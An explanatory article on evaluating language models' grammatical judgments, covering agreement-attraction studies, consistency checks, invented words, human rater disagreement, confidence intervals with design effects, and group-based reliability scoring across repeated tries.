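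Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, ran the full design on eleven base models with up to 4 billion parameters. They crossed the number of the subject, the presence of a mismatched noun and the choice of a right or wrong verb, which gives eight cells. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm (to base 2) of the verb's probability given the words before it:

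surprisal = −log₂ P(verb | preceding words)

In sentences like "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly was designed…", the verb's surprisal averaged 5.5 bits when it was grammatical and 11.3 bits when it wasn't, so the models strongly preferred the right form. But when the subject was singular, a plural noun between it and the verb lowered the wrong verb's surprisal by 2.4 bits, making that verb about five times as likely. People are similarly affected, reading the wrong verb faster in "The key to the cabinets were rusty" than in "The key to the cabinet were rusty".

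The models' results closely matched the human pattern in that construction. In relative clauses, where the distracting noun comes first, the models differed from one another and none reproduced the human pattern. The study examined whether models read as people do, not how often they are right, but in accuracy tests too, a result from one construction or model may not hold for another.

### Questions whose answers constrain one another

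Even without a gold answer, a tester can detect some errors by asking questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. If a model labels a sentence grammatical and later marks a grammar mistake in it, at least one of the answers is wrong.

The simplest version is to reword the question. "Is 'The key to the cabinets are missing' grammatical?" and "Does 'The key to the cabinets are missing' contain a grammar mistake?" should get opposite answers. But a model may also change its answer when it receives the same wording twice, so the tester first has to measure how much it varies by itself. *JudgeSense* does this for models that grade other models' output. *JudgeSense* (2026) covers 25 such models and 880 items, each with two instructions that differ only in wording, and compares agreement across the wordings with each model's agreement with itself on an identical prompt:

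effect of rewording = agreement on the same wording − agreement across wordings

Suppose a model gives the same verdict 96% of the time when the wording stays the same and 90% when it changes (invented figures). Only six of the ten points of disagreement are then due to the wording. In the study, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the effect was large enough to matter in practice by the threshold the researchers had set.

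A stricter test compares the model's explanation of a rule with its judgments of particular sentences. The tester asks the model to explain English verb agreement, then asks it to judge the sentences in the crossed design. The model may explain the rule correctly but fail to apply it, for example by accepting "The key to the cabinets are missing." It may also judge every sentence correctly but explain that the verb agrees with the nearest noun, which would mislead a learner.

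Models often fail to apply rules that they can state. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but made many errors when classifying, writing or editing examples. For grammar, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues gave models a sentence pair with a short model-written explanation of the rule it tested (*Explain-then-Process*, 2025). On BLiMP areas that had been hard for GPT-4o, it scored 90.2% with the relevant explanation, 75.8% with an explanation of an unrelated rule, and only 77.8% with the explanations of all the rules at once. Evidently it could use the right rule when given it, but often didn't pick it out on its own. A test that names the rule in the question will therefore overstate how well a model serves users who don't know which rule applies.

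One of their examples shows how a model can miss a grammatical rule by relying on paraphrases. "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" is grammatical, but "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" is not, because "only" has to apply to the part of the sentence that contains "ever". Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased both sentences, decided from the paraphrases that both were grammatical, and chose the ungrammatical one as clearer.

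A tester can also check a model's judgments against its own usage. The tester asks the model to put "The key to the cabinets vanished" into the present tense, without mentioning agreement. The past tense is the same for singular and plural, so the model has to choose between "vanishes" and "vanish". If it writes "vanishes" but accepts "The key to the cabinets vanish" when asked, its judgment doesn't match its usage. The tester can also ask the model for five ungrammatical sentences of this kind and have it judge them in a new chat.

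Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran checks of this last type on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 491 concepts from several fields. They corrected the agreement rates for chance, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement averaged 0.89 when models wrote an example of a concept and then judged it, but 0.67 when they wrote a non-example and then judged it. Asking for non-examples therefore seems to be the harder and more informative check.

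Checking whether a model is consistent doesn't replace checking whether its answers are correct. In a medical test, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models reproduced more of the errors that doctors had confirmed. This is a correlation among ten models, so it doesn't show that consistency causes errors.

### Words the model hasn't seen

A model may pass "The keys to the cabinet are missing" because that phrase appears in many linguistics papers in its training data. Replacing the words makes recall much less useful. Invented words ensure that no test sentence appeared in training, which is why *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them in all three experiments.

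A plural "-s" on an invented English noun reveals its number. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, avoided this by adding two new words, as single units with no spelling, to the vocabulary of two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text. In one condition, the models could learn which word was singular only from pictures of one or several imaginary creatures, because the captions were otherwise identical. The test sentences had up to three nouns of the opposite number between subject and verb. Both models did better than chance even with three such nouns, so they had learned something general about number. But they did worse with the new words than with real nouns, and worse the more nouns intervened.

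A tester can't add words to a chatbot's vocabulary, but can define new ones in the question. Studdiford and Misra illustrate their idea with a creature called a "snarpus", plural "snarpi". A tester could add "dax", plural "daxen", and ask whether "The snarpus near the daxen are asleep" is grammatical. Neither plural ends in "-s", so the model has to use the definitions.

Unfamiliar words also make a question harder for reasons unrelated to the rule, as people's scores on the disguised olympiad puzzles in LingOly-TOO showed. The crossed design should therefore use both real and invented words. If invented words lower scores equally in all four cells, they probably just made the task harder. If they lower scores mainly in the mismatched cells, the model was relying on familiar combinations where the rule mattered most. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large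 Language Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison, replacing each English word with a fixed nonsense word and comparing natural grammars with artificial ones based only on word position. Models still did better on the natural grammars, but by much less than with real words.

For other languages, the invented words have to fit each language's sound and spelling patterns. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) describes a test in which people and models formed plurals of 30 such words per language, all in the same sentence frame. The number of people who speak a language predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did.

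### Judgments from several speakers

Subject-verb agreement in English has unclear cases. Many British speakers accept "The team are winning", and people disagree about "None of the keys is missing". If one person labels such sentences alone, the test will treat that person's preference as the correct answer. Popa and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in Romanian by marking in advance which pairs contrasted a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one and which contrasted two grammatical sentences, one more natural than the other. Only the first kind can show that a model has broken a rule.

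Speakers also make the errors that the test is meant to detect. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) sets out one explanation, in which a reader who reaches "are" in "The key to the cabinets are rusty" searches memory for a plural subject and sometimes retrieves "cabinets", which is plural but isn't the subject. Speakers who quickly rate single sentences could therefore accept a wrong one. They should see both versions side by side and have time to choose, at least when their answers will be used as the gold answers.

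It also helps to show each speaker only one version of a sentence. With four starts and two verbs, each set of words has eight versions. A tester can divide 80 speakers into eight groups, show each group one version from every set, and collect ten judgments per version. If speakers are also asked to choose between two versions, they should be different people from those who judge single sentences, because seeing both versions will show them what the test is about.

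The tester should then keep the split in each item's judgments as well as the majority answer. One measure is entropy, where p is the share of speakers who chose the first option:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when speakers split evenly. If 19 of 20 speakers agree, H is about 0.29. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) uses this measure on made-up words, where values ranged from 0.29 to 1. It also splits the participants at random into two halves, 1,000 times, to check whether the same items divide opinion in both. An item that consistently divides opinion in both halves is unclear in the language itself, not just because one speaker was careless. Such items should be reported separately in the results.

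### How many items a test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions as a sample from all the questions that the tester might have asked. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A score of 95% on 150 items has a standard error of 1.8 points, which gives an interval of 91.5% to 98.5%. This formula works badly near 100%, where the Wilson interval is a better choice. For the same score, the Wilson interval runs from roughly 90% to 98%, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

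The intervals for single cells are much wider. If a model gets 38 of 40 items right in one cell, its score there is also 95%, but the interval runs from about 84% to 99%. The smallest cell that matters should therefore determine the size of the test.

A perfect score leaves some doubt too. A model with a true error rate of 1% would still get 300 independent items right about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So after 300 items without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of items.

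All of this assumes that the items are independent, which sentences from one template, like BLiMP's, are not. A standard correction, which *GYROval* (2026) describes in connection with a test of cultural values, divides the number of items by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of items per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Suppose a test has 300 sentences from 10 templates, and ρ is 0.3 (an invented figure). The design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 29 = 9.7, so the 300 sentences are equivalent to about 31 independent ones, and a perfect score shows only that the error rate is below about 9%. A tester can't estimate ρ from a perfect score, because every result is the same. In the worst case, ρ is 1, so the test is equivalent to ten independent items and the error rate could be as high as 26%.

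Miller found that standard errors that allow for related questions were between 1.1 and 3 times as large as ordinary ones in two reading tests and a test of maths problems translated into several languages. Writing more sentences from the same templates hardly reduces the error. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a maths test with 100 templates in 15 languages, reports that halving the error in a model's score for one language would take 400 templates, and that more versions of the existing templates would bring only minor gains. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups of related questions as the usual minimum for standard corrections to work well.

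The agreement test could use 100 sets of words, each in a different sentence frame. Each set gives eight sentences, so the model answers 800 questions, but the tester should count only 100 independent cases. If the model makes no errors, it would probably fail on fewer than 3% of similar sets.

Repeated answers don't count as extra items either. Miller recommends asking each question several times, averaging the scores and calculating the standard error from those averages. In his example, where questions range from easy to hard, asking twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. He advises against reducing the randomness of the model's word choices to get steadier answers, because that changes the behaviour being tested and can make the score less precise.

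When two models take the same test, the tester should compare them question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so the question-by-question differences between them vary less than their scores do. Even so, *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often small enough to be due to chance.

### Typical and dependable performance

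An average score describes a model's typical performance. Someone who relies on a chatbot to proofread a contract also needs to know whether it will get the same kind of sentence right every time. A score for that consistency can be much lower than the average.

Kelly and colleagues measured both with 544 questions that people find easy. The questions form 136 groups of four, each consisting of one question and three close variants. They asked each question six times. From the number of correct answers c, they calculated the chance that four tries drawn at random from the six would all be right:

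chance that four tries are all right = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct answers. A model with five correct answers out of six has a single-try score of 83%, but its chance of getting all four tries right is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the chances for the four questions gives the chance that all 16 tries in a group are right.

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 tries right |
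|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on one try and by 29 points on the stricter measure.

Some of the drop occurs because a single error among 16 tries fails the whole group. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread randomly across tries, it would have passed only about 70% of the groups (0.978¹⁶). It passed 92% because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries and half from questions that it got right only some of the time. Repeating a question reveals inconsistent answers, but a gold answer is needed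 to detect questions that a model gets wrong every time.

Close variants are worth including because a model that fails one question in a group of four often gets the other three right. A test with only one version of each sentence would often miss the version the model gets wrong. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any error had errors on just one question. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

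These scores can't be used to estimate how well models answer linguistic questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, more than half of the questions include an image, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. The nine best models passed 83% to 97% of the text-only groups. Only the method of scoring by group carries over to linguistic questions.

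Group scoring also suits crossed designs, because shortcuts earn no credit. *Learning from Context* (2026), a study of an experimental type of language model, changes only "key" to "keys" in "The key near the cabinets is still here" and counts a success only if the model prefers the right verb in both versions. The nearest-noun rule gives "are" in both, so it always fails. On the four cells of the agreement test, the rule would score 50% if items were scored separately, but it would pass none of the groups.

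A typical error rate is enough for planning bulk labelling, but the stricter figure matters more to a proofreader. It still has to be compared with a human figure, which Kelly and colleagues don't have. Their human participants answered only the first question in each group, once each, and got 91% right on the questions in the final set. To measure how dependable people are, a tester would have to give the same speakers all the variants on several occasions.
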